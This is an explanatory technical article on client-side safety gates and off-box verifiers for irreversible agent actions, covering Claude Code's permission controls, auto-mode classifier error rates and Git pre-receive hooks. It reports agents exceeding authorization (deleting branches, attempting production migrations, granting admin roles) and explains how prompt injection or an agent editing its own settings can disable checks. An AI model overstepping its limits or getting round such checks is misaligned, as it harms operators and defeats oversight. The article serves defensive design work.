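# Client-side safety gates and off-box verifiers for irreversible actions by AI systems

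## What are client-side gates, off-box verifiers and irreversible actions?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act on computer systems. Agents now push code, delete storage, send messages and move money, and some of these actions cannot be undone. Operators therefore add checks that a proposed action must pass before it runs.

A client-side gate is a check that runs inside the client or in files that the user or the agent can change. The client is the program on the user's or operator's machine that runs the agent, passes on its tool calls and displays prompts. An off-box verifier is a check that runs where neither the agent nor its client can alter it, and the action takes effect only if the check passes. Both can apply the same rule, such as "ask a person before deleting a production volume", but they protect differently because different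 people and programs can switch the rule off.

### The path of one request

Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up a software project. The agent lists the project's cloud resources, finds the production storage volume, which holds all the customers' data, and concludes from its old-looking name that it is a leftover. Deleting it would be a mistake like the one an agent made at the software company PocketOS.

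The model outputs only text, so it cannot delete anything by itself. Part of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, here `delete_volume` and the volume's identifier. The client extracts the tool call and may show the developer a prompt. If nothing stops the call, the client builds a request to the cloud provider, attaches a credential such as an access token, and sends the request over the network. The provider's server confirms that the token is valid and covers deletion, and the storage system then releases the volume. Releasing the volume is the effect, a change outside the agent's own workspace.

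In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that the user who set the task, the agent that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. A valid token is therefore weak evidence that anyone wanted a particular deletion.

A check can sit at four places along the path:

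- **The model's instructions.** The operator writes "never delete production resources" into the text that the model reads before it starts. This costs almost nothing and applies to every tool. But a model that has misjudged which volume is the production one will break the rule while believing that it complies.
- **The client.** Code in the client intercepts the tool call before it goes out. It has the whole conversation and the project files at hand, so it can put a well-informed question to the developer. It is also an ordinary program on a machine where the user, and often the agent, can write files.
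- **A boundary around the agent.** All traffic from the agent passes through a gateway or monitor. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes a gateway of this type, which stands inside the company's network but apart from the agents, so that they cannot modify or bypass its rules.
- **The system that holds the resource.** The provider's server can refuse the deletion, demand a second approval or delay it. Requests from the web console and from other people's scripts end up here too.

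Checks further along this path have less context for a request but more control over it. The client has the developer's request in plain words. A boundary monitor inspects only outgoing traffic, but it covers traffic from both tool calls and scripts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the same trade-off. Confinement at this level covers routes that checks on tool calls may miss, but its precision depends on how well a policy maps onto raw requests. The server has the best information about the volume, including whether a database is using it and when somebody last wrote to it, but almost none about why the request arrived.

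### When an action can no longer be called back

An action becomes irreversible at the moment it leaves the system's control if nobody can then undo its effect with acceptable effort or expense. Irreversibility is a matter of degree because it depends on how much effort or expense undoing the effect would take.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which software can always roll back by cutting text off the end, from the state of the outside world, which it can roll back only in part. An action there counts as irreversible when no compensation exists or when the compensation costs too much. *POLAR* (2026) likewise credits earlier work on reinforcement learning with replacing a yes-or-no criterion by a graded one. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn the idea into five classes:

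1. no effect;
2. restorable;
3. compensable, where a known further action reaches an equivalent state at a bounded cost;
4. hard to recover, where somebody else must step in or the effort has no clear limit;
5. irreversible.

On this account, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, whoever restores it has the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A deletion can meet the last condition, but a disclosure can't, because an outsider has already received the information.

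| Action | What recovery can achieve | When the chance ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting the volume, with a separate backup | The data return, minus whatever people wrote after the backup | When the backup expires or somebody deletes it |
| Deleting the volume, with no backup | Nothing, unless the provider keeps deleted volumes for a while | When the server carries out the deletion, or when the provider's grace period runs out |
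| Posting an access key in public | A replacement key stops further use; it does not undo copying or earlier use | When the first outsider receives the key |
| Paying an invoice | Cancellation at first; later only a refund, which usually depends on the recipient | At settlement, when the money has finally changed hands |

A backup offers no protection against the agent if it sits on the same volume as the original data, or if the token that deletes the volume can also delete the backup. Restoring a backup can also erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi ran file tests in which a later edit to a separate paragraph followed the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the later edit in all four test files, while a merge that compared the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. Similarly, an operator who restores a production volume from last night's backup can lose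 this morning's orders.

*Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before every destructive action, which makes much local damage recoverable. It acknowledges that sent emails, published messages and calls to third parties may be unrecoverable, and it recommends human approval for irreversible external actions. There is little information on payments, but *Task-State Governance* (2026) classifies completed financial settlements as irreversible, along with deleted account archives.

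The sources disagree about whether sending a message is reversible. *Task-State Governance* treats an erroneous notification as one that a cancellation message can offset. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message later. The first view seems right for a message that gives the wrong meeting time, and the second seems right for one that contains an access key.

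So a tool's name does not determine its class. When Sufi re-rated 148 tools from the paper's accompanying registry, with heavy AI assistance, only 75 of his ratings matched the draft labels. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider had been watching and who could perform the recovery. The paper is a preprint from a small lab, so its five classes are more useful as vocabulary than its individual labels are as findings. But the disagreement is what one would expect if reversibility depends on each deployment's backups and permissions. A gate that checks only for the word "delete" will be too strict in one company and too lax in another.

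The point of no return also limits where a check can be useful. For the volume, all four places come before that point. For a leaked key, the boundary around the agent is the last useful place for a check once the agent has the key in its context, because the receiving server may belong to the attacker.

### The reference monitor

The theory behind such checks is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and commissioned a panel to work out how. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), found that the controls in commercial systems were meant to contain accidents and errors, and that a hostile user with a legitimate account could modify the operating system and bypass them.

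Anderson based the remedy on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data, programs or devices against a list of what that user or program may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it on every attempt, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without complete analysis and testing, nobody can know whether it meets the first two requirements.

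The report applies these to the HIS 635, a machine running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own stretch of memory. But for input and output, the program called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory limit suspended, so the register did not check every memory access. Counting the supervisor as part of the check would not solve this, because the supervisor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. An agent's client has much the same gap if it inspects calls to `delete_volume` but also lets the agent run arbitrary shell commands, since a short script can send the same deletion request without using that tool.

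Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave the "always invoked" requirement its usual name, complete mediation, which means the system must check that every access to every object is authorized, during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that its designers should distrust any shortcut that relies on the result of an earlier check. For example, the developer may approve the deletion of an empty volume at noon, and a colleague may have put a database on it by one o'clock. Zhou and Zhang observe that agents make complete mediation harder, because a single agent action can set off effects across several tools and services, and a delayed operation can run after its approval is no longer valid.

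Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that systems should refuse by default. If a gate allows only the commands on a list and its author forgets one, somebody soon finds it blocked and complains. A command missing from a list of forbidden commands gets through, and the omission may go unnoticed for years.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. In practice, the TCB is everything that has to work correctly for a guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means only that a fault in that part can break the guarantee.

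For a client-side gate on the volume, the list includes the client, its settings files, the laptop's operating system and every account that can write to any of these. If the agent can write to the settings files, it is on the list too, and the check then depends on the good behaviour of the agent it is supposed to restrain. For a rule at the provider's server, the list includes the provider's software, the rule and the administrators who can change it, but not the client.

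### What "off-box" means

A verifier is off-box in a useful sense only if the agent cannot change it. For example, a deletion rule in the provider's account settings may be stored on a remote machine, but it does not qualify if the agent's token can also edit those settings.

Conversely, a monitor can share a physical computer with the agent and still qualify as off-box. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) proposed that designers think of a secure system as a set of physically separate components and use a small security kernel to run them all on one processor. Anderson had already recommended exploring a design in which such a kernel gives each user a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. When this design is applied to an AI agent, the agent runs inside the virtual machine and the monitor runs outside it on the host. Hempel,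 Loose and colleagues built such a system in *KAIROS* (2026). The agent may control everything in its virtual machine and still be unable to edit the monitor.

This arrangement makes the isolation layer part of the trusted computing base, so a flaw that lets the agent escape the virtual machine also breaks the guarantee. It protects the monitor from the agent and anything running beside it, but not from a developer with administrator rights on the host, who can open and change the monitor's files. The monitor protects no better than a client-side gate against that developer, so a description of a check as off-box needs to specify who cannot reach it.

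### Three threats

An unwanted deletion request can arise in three different ways, and a check that works against one may be useless against another.

The agent may be wrong, as in the example, where it took an old-looking name as evidence that nobody used the volume. Since nobody is trying to bypass the gate in such a case, a client-side prompt that shows the volume's size and the time of the last write has a decent chance of catching the error. Saltzer and Schroeder called such features mistake prevention and did not count them as security, though they granted that where such features exist, a breach is more likely to be deliberate than accidental. That inference is weaker for agents, because an agent that meets a refusal may try another way to finish its task, such as a shell script, without anyone having hostile intent.

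In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page, a bug report or a file in the project. A language model receives its user's request and this material as one stream of text and does not reliably tell instructions from data. A planted note saying that the old volume must be deleted before the build can pass may therefore lead to the same tool call as the honest mistake. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a case of the confused deputy, the security term for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

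In a prompt injection attack, the client is genuine and the token is valid, so a server that checks only whether the token permits deletion will carry out the deletion. Running the check off-box is therefore not enough to stop injection. The check must also test for something the attacker's text cannot supply, such as a separate confirmation from the developer. *ActPlane* (2026), a design for enforcing agent policies in the operating system, requires enforcement to hold under both the agent's own errors and prompt injection.

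An altered client can defeat the protection even if the model behaves perfectly. A developer who is tired of confirmation prompts may switch them off, or malware may patch the program file so that each prompt is approved automatically. The token still works, and the only checks left are those the client cannot change. These threats can also combine. If hostile text steers an agent that can write to its client's settings, the agent can disable the prompt and then delete the volume.

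## Why can a modified client get past its own safety checks?

A modified client can get past its own checks because the server that carries out the action cannot observe them. The server receives only the request that the client sends after a check has passed, and a client without the check can send the same request.

### Identical messages

Suppose again that an agent is about to delete the production volume. The genuine client shows a prompt, the developer clicks "approve", and the client sends the cloud provider a message containing the volume's name and the access token. Now suppose somebody alters the client so that the prompt never appears.

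1. The server bases its decision on the messages it receives and on what it has already stored, such as who owns the volume.
2. When its check passes, the genuine client sends a certain message, which includes the token.
3. The modified client holds the same token and runs whatever code its author chose, so it can send the same message without running the check.
4. The server then has the same information in both cases, so it has to treat both requests alike.

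The server's decision is a function D(*m*, *s*) of the message *m* and its stored state *s*, so equal inputs give equal outputs. If the genuine and modified clients send the same message when the server is in the same state, the server either accepts both requests or refuses both, and if it refuses both, the genuine client can no longer delete anything. Improving the client's check makes no difference, because the modified version would leave out even a flawless test for production volumes.

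The argument applies only to requests that the genuine client sometimes sends. If the genuine client never sends a request to delete a production volume, the server can refuse that request from everybody. The server is then enforcing the rule, and the client's check only avoids sending a request that would be refused. The argument does apply to any action that a person may approve, because the genuine client sometimes sends requests for it.

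Some obvious fixes don't work. A modified client can send the same "user approved" field and version number as the original, and it can sign requests with the same key if that key is stored in the program. Encrypting the connection stops outsiders from reading or changing the traffic, but the modified client is one end of the connection. A server may detect odd patterns, such as approvals arriving faster than anyone could click, but a careful attacker can slow the requests down.

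The argument rests on two premises, and it fails if either is false.

One premise is that the client can produce everything the server requires. This is false if the server requires evidence the client cannot forge, such as a confirmation the developer signs on a separate device. Hardware-signed evidence about the client's software might also work, but it has its own difficulties.

The other premise is that the client holds the credentials. This is partly false for cloud sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which normally runs on the developer's machine. According to Anthropic, the agent in a cloud session runs in a virtual machine that never receives the developer's credential for GitHub, the code-hosting service. The virtual machine holds only a short-lived credential for that session, and a proxy outside it adds the real one to outgoing requests. The proxy also rejects branch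 deletions. A client modified inside the virtual machine could therefore skip every prompt but could not delete a branch through the proxy. It could still push bad code to any branch that GitHub's rules let the session update.

### Claude Code's server-managed settings

Claude Code is also a good example of a client-side gate because Anthropic is unusually candid about the limits of its controls. A company can use a web console to set a policy for all its developers, such as one that forbids the agent to read files containing secrets or stops developers from turning off permission prompts. Each client fetches the policy when it starts and every hour after that.

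The policy comes from a server, but the client enforces it. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* therefore calls the settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a device that the company does not manage, a user can bypass them without administrator rights. The page lists these cases:

| Situation | What happens to the policy |
| --- | --- |
| Altered program | The user can bypass any client-side control |
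| Edited local copy of the policy | The edited copy applies at startup; the next successful fetch restores most settings, and a few stay changed until the client restarts |
| Deleted local copy | The client behaves as on a first launch, so a session may open before the policy arrives |
| Old version of the program | Versions older than the feature neither fetch nor apply the policy |
| Account in another organisation | The client does not receive the policy |
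| Another model provider | The client skips the fetch |
| Failed fetch | The saved copy applies; without one, no server-managed policy applies |
| Intercepted network traffic | The settings may change on their way to the client |

Several of these can happen without bad intent, such as when a network fails or someone puts off an update. In later documentation, Anthropic adds the case of an automated build job that logs in with a key from the company's developer console. That key belongs to a separate organisation in Anthropic's system, so the policy from the other console never reaches the job.

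If Claude Code cannot fetch the policy at startup, by default it continues with the saved policy if there is one. A machine that has never fetched the policy therefore fails open and runs without it. A company can make the client fail closed with the `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting, which makes it exit if it cannot get a fresh policy at startup. Nobody at the company can then start Claude Code while Anthropic's server is out of reach. Even with this setting, the hourly refresh fails open, so when an administrator tightens a rule, the change may not reach a session that is already running.

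The fail-closed setting covers little besides failed fetches. A session that uses another model provider never attempts the fetch, so it starts without waiting. The client itself reads and enforces the setting, so a modified client can ignore it.

Anthropic has also added protection against edits to the saved copy of the policy. The client now waits for the server to confirm any saved values that could redirect or intercept the next fetch before applying them. Otherwise, an edited policy could prevent the client from fetching the correct one. This helps against someone who can change a file but runs the unmodified client.

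### Managed devices and signed programs

On a managed device, the company's administrators control the system's configuration, usually through mobile device management (MDM) software, and can store the policy where only an administrator can change it. Anthropic recommends this for stronger enforcement because the operating system then protects the policy file from the user. Anthropic also offers a minimum-version setting that stops an outdated client from starting, but it does not end a session that is already open.

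A developer without administrator rights cannot edit such a policy file, and neither can an agent running with that developer's rights. Prompt injection therefore cannot make the agent rewrite its own policy. But the policy restricts only programs that read the file, so a developer can still bypass it by running a modified client that ignores it.

Code signing addresses that gap. The publisher computes a digital signature over the program file with a private key, and the operating system verifies the signature before running the program. Any change to the file invalidates the signature. If administrators let the device run only programs from approved publishers, the altered client will not start.

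Together these measures stop an ordinary user, or malware with only that user's rights, from running a modified client on a managed laptop. They do not stop an administrator or an attacker who exploits a flaw to gain administrator rights. Someone without special rights can still get around them in two ways. They can use an approved general-purpose program, such as a script interpreter, to send the deletion request if the program can read the token. They can also copy the token to an unmanaged laptop. The server cannot tell that laptop's requests from the managed laptop's, because the signature check on the managed laptop adds nothing to the requests it sends. Device management therefore reduces the number of people who can run a modified client but does not help the server recognise one.

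### Gates on a genuine client

Usually nobody has tampered with the client, and the check runs. How much it then catches depends on the type of gate.

Permission rules allow a tool call, block it, or require a prompt. Claude Code applies blocking rules first, then prompt rules, then allow rules. Anthropic notes that the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so a model that misunderstands its instructions still cannot get past them by arguing. However, a blocking rule matches the command as written. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code also warns that a control on the built-in file tools does not automatically cover the shell.

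**Hooks** are user-defined commands that the client runs at fixed points, such as before every tool call. A hook can apply a test that a simple rule cannot express, such as checking whether a volume is on the company's list of production resources. Anthropic recommends hooks for actions that must happen every time, whatever the model decides. Users can switch hooks off, as they can with client-side hooks in Git, the version-control system.

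Permission prompts leave the decision to a person, and people get tired of them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post from August 2026, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts. That figure alone proves little, since most requests are harmless, so the company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

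The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that was not theirs, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts. Developers are probably more careful with their own production systems. But even if they refused three times as often, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

Many users also weaken the gate through its ordinary settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Even when a prompt appears, the agent may have written the description that the person approves, as *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) points out.

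**Classifiers** replace the person with a second model. Claude Code does this in auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default for interactive terminal sessions.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes three tiers of actions. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without review by the classifier, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Edits to files inside the project directory also skip the classifier, because developers can review them later through version control. All other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, go to the classifier.

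The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The client removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also removes tool output, where an attacker may have planted instructions. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

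Auto mode is not an off-box verifier, even if the classifier's model is on another machine, because the client controls whether the classifier runs and whether its verdict takes effect. The cloud provider will delete the volume without the classifier's approval. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, ran the official Claude Code program with gpt-5.6-luna, a model from another company, as the classifier. This suggests that whoever configures the client can also choose the model that checks its actions.

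### How often auto mode is wrong

In Anthropic's March tests, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from the company's own employees. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the company.

The 17% that Anthropic calls "the honest number" comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

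In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

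Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same kind of judgement in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and got far worse results. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or scope often was not, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" on a cluster that also ran other people's jobs. The tasks, all in simulated environments, covered deleting code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 went beyond what the request authorized. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 (81.0%) through and blocked 19.8% of the authorized actions.

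Part of the cause was the exemption for edits inside the project. The test environments kept their lists of jobs and stored files in the project directory, and when the agent could not find the expected command, it often edited those lists directly. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of the 93 were unauthorized. The classifier reviewed none of the 93. Some real projects do keep live configuration in project files, but with most cloud providers, editing a local file will not delete a volume, so this part of the result may not apply to ordinary storage.

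The exemption does not explain all of the errors. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

| Test | Harmful actions | Missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls |
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.4% of the same calls |
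| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |

The last row comes from the experiment with paid testers, in which auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side and used one agent model, with a single run per request. Another model labelled the actions, although a human annotator agreed with it in 44 of 50 sampled cases. The classifier has also changed since their test in April 2026. Still, the pattern across the table makes sense. Auto mode is good at recognising commands that are dangerous in any context, but much worse at judging whether the user meant a particular target,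 which is the kind of error involved in deleting the wrong volume.

Anthropic's August post also reports that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks supplied by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks bypassed, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test shows little about what the gate adds. The programmer Willison (2026) responded that he would like more independent confirmation.

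### What the error rates mean in practice

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful, and auto mode performs as it did in Anthropic's March tests. The base rate of harmful actions is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 8.3 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Harmless | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |

Auto mode would block about 48 actions, about one in six of them harmful. That is a tolerable rate of false alarms, particularly since the agent can often find another way to do the job. Without the gate, all 10 harmful actions would go ahead.

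For irreversible actions, the chance that at least one gets through may matter more than the average. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the 10 passes is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. At the miss rate Ji and colleagues found for ambiguous requests, about eight of the 10 would pass.

The classifier's second stage also gives up some safety for convenience. The fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. In this example, it would let through 0.7 harmful actions and raise about 850 false alarms. The second stage removes about 810 of those false alarms but lets through roughly one more harmful action. That tradeoff seems good for everyday coding but doubtful for deleting production storage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

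### Why keep client-side gates?

The argument for client-side gates is that most incidents so far did not require a modified client. In 2026, AI laboratories reported agents that acted outside the scope their operators had authorized. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, and another that attempted migrations on a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to a model taking more initiative than the user intended. An unmodified client with a decent check might stop such actions.

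The client also has information that the server lacks. In one case Anthropic describes, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. If the account had the right to grant that role, the cloud provider would have received a valid request. The words "read-only" appeared only in the conversation, and auto mode blocked the action because the role did not match what the user had asked for. In another case, the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

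Speed is another advantage, at least for simple checks. The command analyser in Weng's prototype took 0.056 milliseconds on average, so a client could run something similar before every command without a noticeable delay. A classifier is slower because it needs a call to a model, and Anthropic exempts edits inside the project partly to avoid that delay.

Some losses also never involve a server. A single Git command can discard a day's work that exists only on a developer's laptop. No rule at GitHub or a cloud provider could prevent this, because neither receives a request. The check has to run on the developer's machine, either in the client or in the operating system. Auto mode now gives the classifier the state of the repository before such a command runs.

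## How does a pre-receive hook change what is guaranteed?

A pre-receive hook is a script that a Git server runs during every push, after the new data arrive and before the server updates any branch. If the script rejects the push, no branch changes. This allows a guarantee about the branch itself, for example that no push can erase commits from it. The guarantee holds for every client, including one modified to skip its own checks, because the script runs on the server.

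### Commits, branches and pushes

Git records a project's history as a chain of commits, each of which is a snapshot of the project's files with an author, a message and a pointer to the previous commit. Git names each commit with a long number computed from the commit's contents, including that pointer. Anyone who alters an old commit therefore gets a new commit with a different name, and has to recreate every later commit.

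Git's *Branches in a Nutshell* describes a branch as a "lightweight movable pointer" to one commit. Most projects keep their shared version on a branch named `main`. Each developer works in a clone, which is a copy of the repository and its history. A push sends the server any commits it lacks, along with a request to move one or more branch pointers.

Suppose `main` on the server points to C, and an agent has tidied up the history on its own machine by replacing B and C with a single commit X:

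```
A---B---C     main on the server
 \
  X           the agent's version
```

Git defines a fast-forward as an update in which the new commit descends from the old one, so no history is lost. Moving `main` from C to X is not a fast-forward. It drops B and C from the branch, and colleagues who build on X continue without them. `git push` normally rejects such an update unless the developer overrides it with the `--force` option, which is why it is called a force push.

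That refusal usually comes from the client, which does not send the request. A server with Git's default settings would accept the rewritten branch. Deleting a branch does not require force, since Git allows deletions unless the server's configuration or hooks forbid them.

After a force push, commits B and C stay on the server for a while without belonging to any branch. Git's clean-up command eventually removes them, at a time nobody chose, though a colleague's clone may still contain them. So a force push can often be undone at first but may later become irreversible.

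### Hooks on the developer's machine

Git's hooks are scripts that run at fixed points, like those of Claude Code. In most hooks that run before a change, the script stops the change by ending with an exit status other than zero, the usual way for a program to report failure. Five hooks matter here:

| Hook | Where it runs | When it runs | What a refusal does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `pre-commit` | Developer's machine | Before Git creates a commit | Git creates no commit |
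| `pre-push` | Developer's machine | Before Git sends any commits | Git sends nothing |
| `pre-receive` | Server | Once per push, before any branch moves | No branch moves |
| `update` | Server | Once per branch, just before it moves | That branch stays; others can still move |
| `post-receive` | Server | After the branches have moved | Nothing |

The first two are client-side gates. A developer or an agent can skip both with the documented option `--no-verify`. Git also does not copy these hooks when somebody clones a repository. Its documentation recommends enforcing policies on the server.

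According to GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026), an administrator can now define a local hook once in a machine's system-wide configuration instead of adding a file to each repository. The hook then applies to every repository on that machine, including fresh clones. But Git also documents a setting that switches the hook off in a single repository. An agent that can edit that repository's configuration can therefore disable the hook there without administrator rights.

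Local hooks are still useful as early warnings. A worked example in Git's documentation pairs server scripts that enforce the rules with client scripts that help developers find out that the server will reject a push. An agent benefits in the same way, because it can fix a problem before sending anything.

### One push, step by step

When somebody pushes, a program on the client talks to a program on the server, `git receive-pack`. With the hooks in place, a push goes as follows:

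1. The server lists its branches and the commit that each one points to.
2. For each branch that the client wants to change, it sends the old value, the new value and the branch's name. It also sends the commits and files that the server lacks.
3. The server puts the incoming data in quarantine, a temporary directory whose contents other programs using the repository cannot see.
4. The server runs the pre-receive hook once. The hook reads one line per branch, with the old value, the new value and the name. An old value of all zeros means that the push creates the branch, and a new value of all zeros means that it deletes the branch.
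5. If the hook exits with anything but zero, the server rejects the whole push and deletes the quarantined data.
6. If the hook exits with zero, the server moves the data into permanent storage and runs the update hook for each branch.
7. The server locks each branch that passed, confirms that it still has the old value, and moves the pointer.
8. The server runs the post-receive hook, typically to send notifications or start other jobs.

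Git runs the pre-receive hook before its own fast-forward checks, so a push that rewrites history can still reach the script. The script's output goes back to the client. GitHub's *Working with pre-receive hooks* shows a developer's screen with the script's message above the line "pre-receive hook declined". An agent can read that message too, and a clear one makes the agent more likely to correct the push instead of looking for another way into the repository.

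The difference between pre-receive and update hooks matters when a push changes several branches. If an agent pushes a harmless new branch and a rewritten `main` together, a pre-receive hook that rejects the rewrite blocks both. An update hook with the same rule blocks only the change to `main`, unless the client requested an all-or-nothing push.

### A hook for the main branch

The script below refuses to delete `main` or rewrite its history. It leaves other branches alone.

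```sh
#!/bin/sh
while read old new ref
do
    test "$ref" = refs/heads/main || continue

    if expr "$new" : '0*$' >/dev/null
    then
        echo "Nobody may delete main."
        exit 1
    fi

    # An all-zero old value means that main is new.
    expr "$old" : '0*$' >/dev/null && continue

    if ! git merge-base --is-ancestor "$old" "$new"
    then
        echo "New commits must build on the current main."
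        exit 1
    fi
done
exit 0
```

The two `expr` lines test whether a value consists only of zeros. The `git merge-base --is-ancestor` command follows the pointers back from the new commit and succeeds only if it reaches the old one. The script also refuses if the command fails for another reason, such as an old value that doesn't name a real commit, so it is fail-closed in that respect.

Suppose somebody has altered the agent's client so that it shows no prompts, runs no local hooks and forces every push. The client sends three pushes in a row. `main` starts at commit C, and the letters stand for full commit names.

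| Push | What the hook reads | What it finds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary: D, built on C | `C D refs/heads/main` | C is an ancestor of D | `main` moves to D |
| Rewritten: X, built on A | `D X refs/heads/main` | D is not an ancestor of X | The server refuses; `main` stays at D |
| Deletion | `D 000… refs/heads/main` | The new value is all zeros | The server refuses; `main` stays at D |

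A genuine client would get the same three results. The `--force` option cannot make a server accept a push that it is configured to deny. An operator who wants to refuse deletions and rewrites on every branch can use Git's server settings `receive.denyDeletes` and `receive.denyNonFastForwards` instead of a script. The script is useful when developers should remain free to rewrite their own branches.

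A client could also send a false old value in step 2, claiming that `main` is still at A and asking to move it to X. The hook would read `A X refs/heads/main`, find that A is an ancestor of X, and accept the push. But in step 7 the server compares the claimed value with the real one, finds D instead of A, and does not move the branch. The same check stops a client that claims `main` does not exist yet.

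The client can also attach text to a push for the hook to read, but a modified client can forge a note such as "approved=yes". A signed push is stronger because the client signs the request together with a number the server issued for that session. The hook can then check which key signed it and whether the signature might be a replay from another session. But the signature isn't evidence of a prompt if the client can use the key freely. The script above avoids this problem because it needs no evidence about what happened on the client.

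### Two pushes at the same time

Suppose `main` points to commit D and two agents push at the same time, one with commit E and the other with commit F, both built on D. The server runs the hook for each push, and both pass because D is an ancestor of both commits. If the server then simply wrote the two values in turn, `main` would move to E and then to F, and the branch would lose E even though both checks had passed.

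The comparison in step 7 prevents this. The technique, called compare-and-swap, writes a new value only if the current value is the expected one. If the push with E gets the lock first, `main` is still at D, the expected value, so the server moves it to E. When the other push gets the lock, `main` is at E instead of D, so the server rejects the push. The second agent has to fetch E, combine it with its own work and push again.

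Saltzer and Schroeder's distrust of results from earlier checks applies here, because the branch may change after the hook decides but before the server moves it. Git therefore ties the decision to one exact move. If the hook approves moving the branch from D to F, the server makes that move or none. For the same reason, the script should test the old value it reads from the push. If it looked up the current value itself, it might test a different value from the one the server later compares.

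The comparison does not replace the hook, since an ordinary force push sends the true current value and passes. Git has a more careful option, `--force-with-lease`, which overwrites a branch only if it still points to the commit the developer expects. By default, the expected commit is the one the developer's clone last recorded for that branch. A background program that keeps fetching updates defeats this protection, according to Git's manual, because it updates the record without the developer having looked at the new commits. The option is also another client-side gate, because whoever pushes decides whether to use it.

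### The guarantee as an invariant

An invariant is a statement that stays true however a system changes. Let m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on be the commits that `main` points to, starting when the operator installs the hook and continuing after each accepted push. Let H(m) be the set of all commits that one can reach from m by following the pointers back, including m itself. Then:

H(m₀) ⊆ H(m₁) ⊆ H(m₂) ⊆ …

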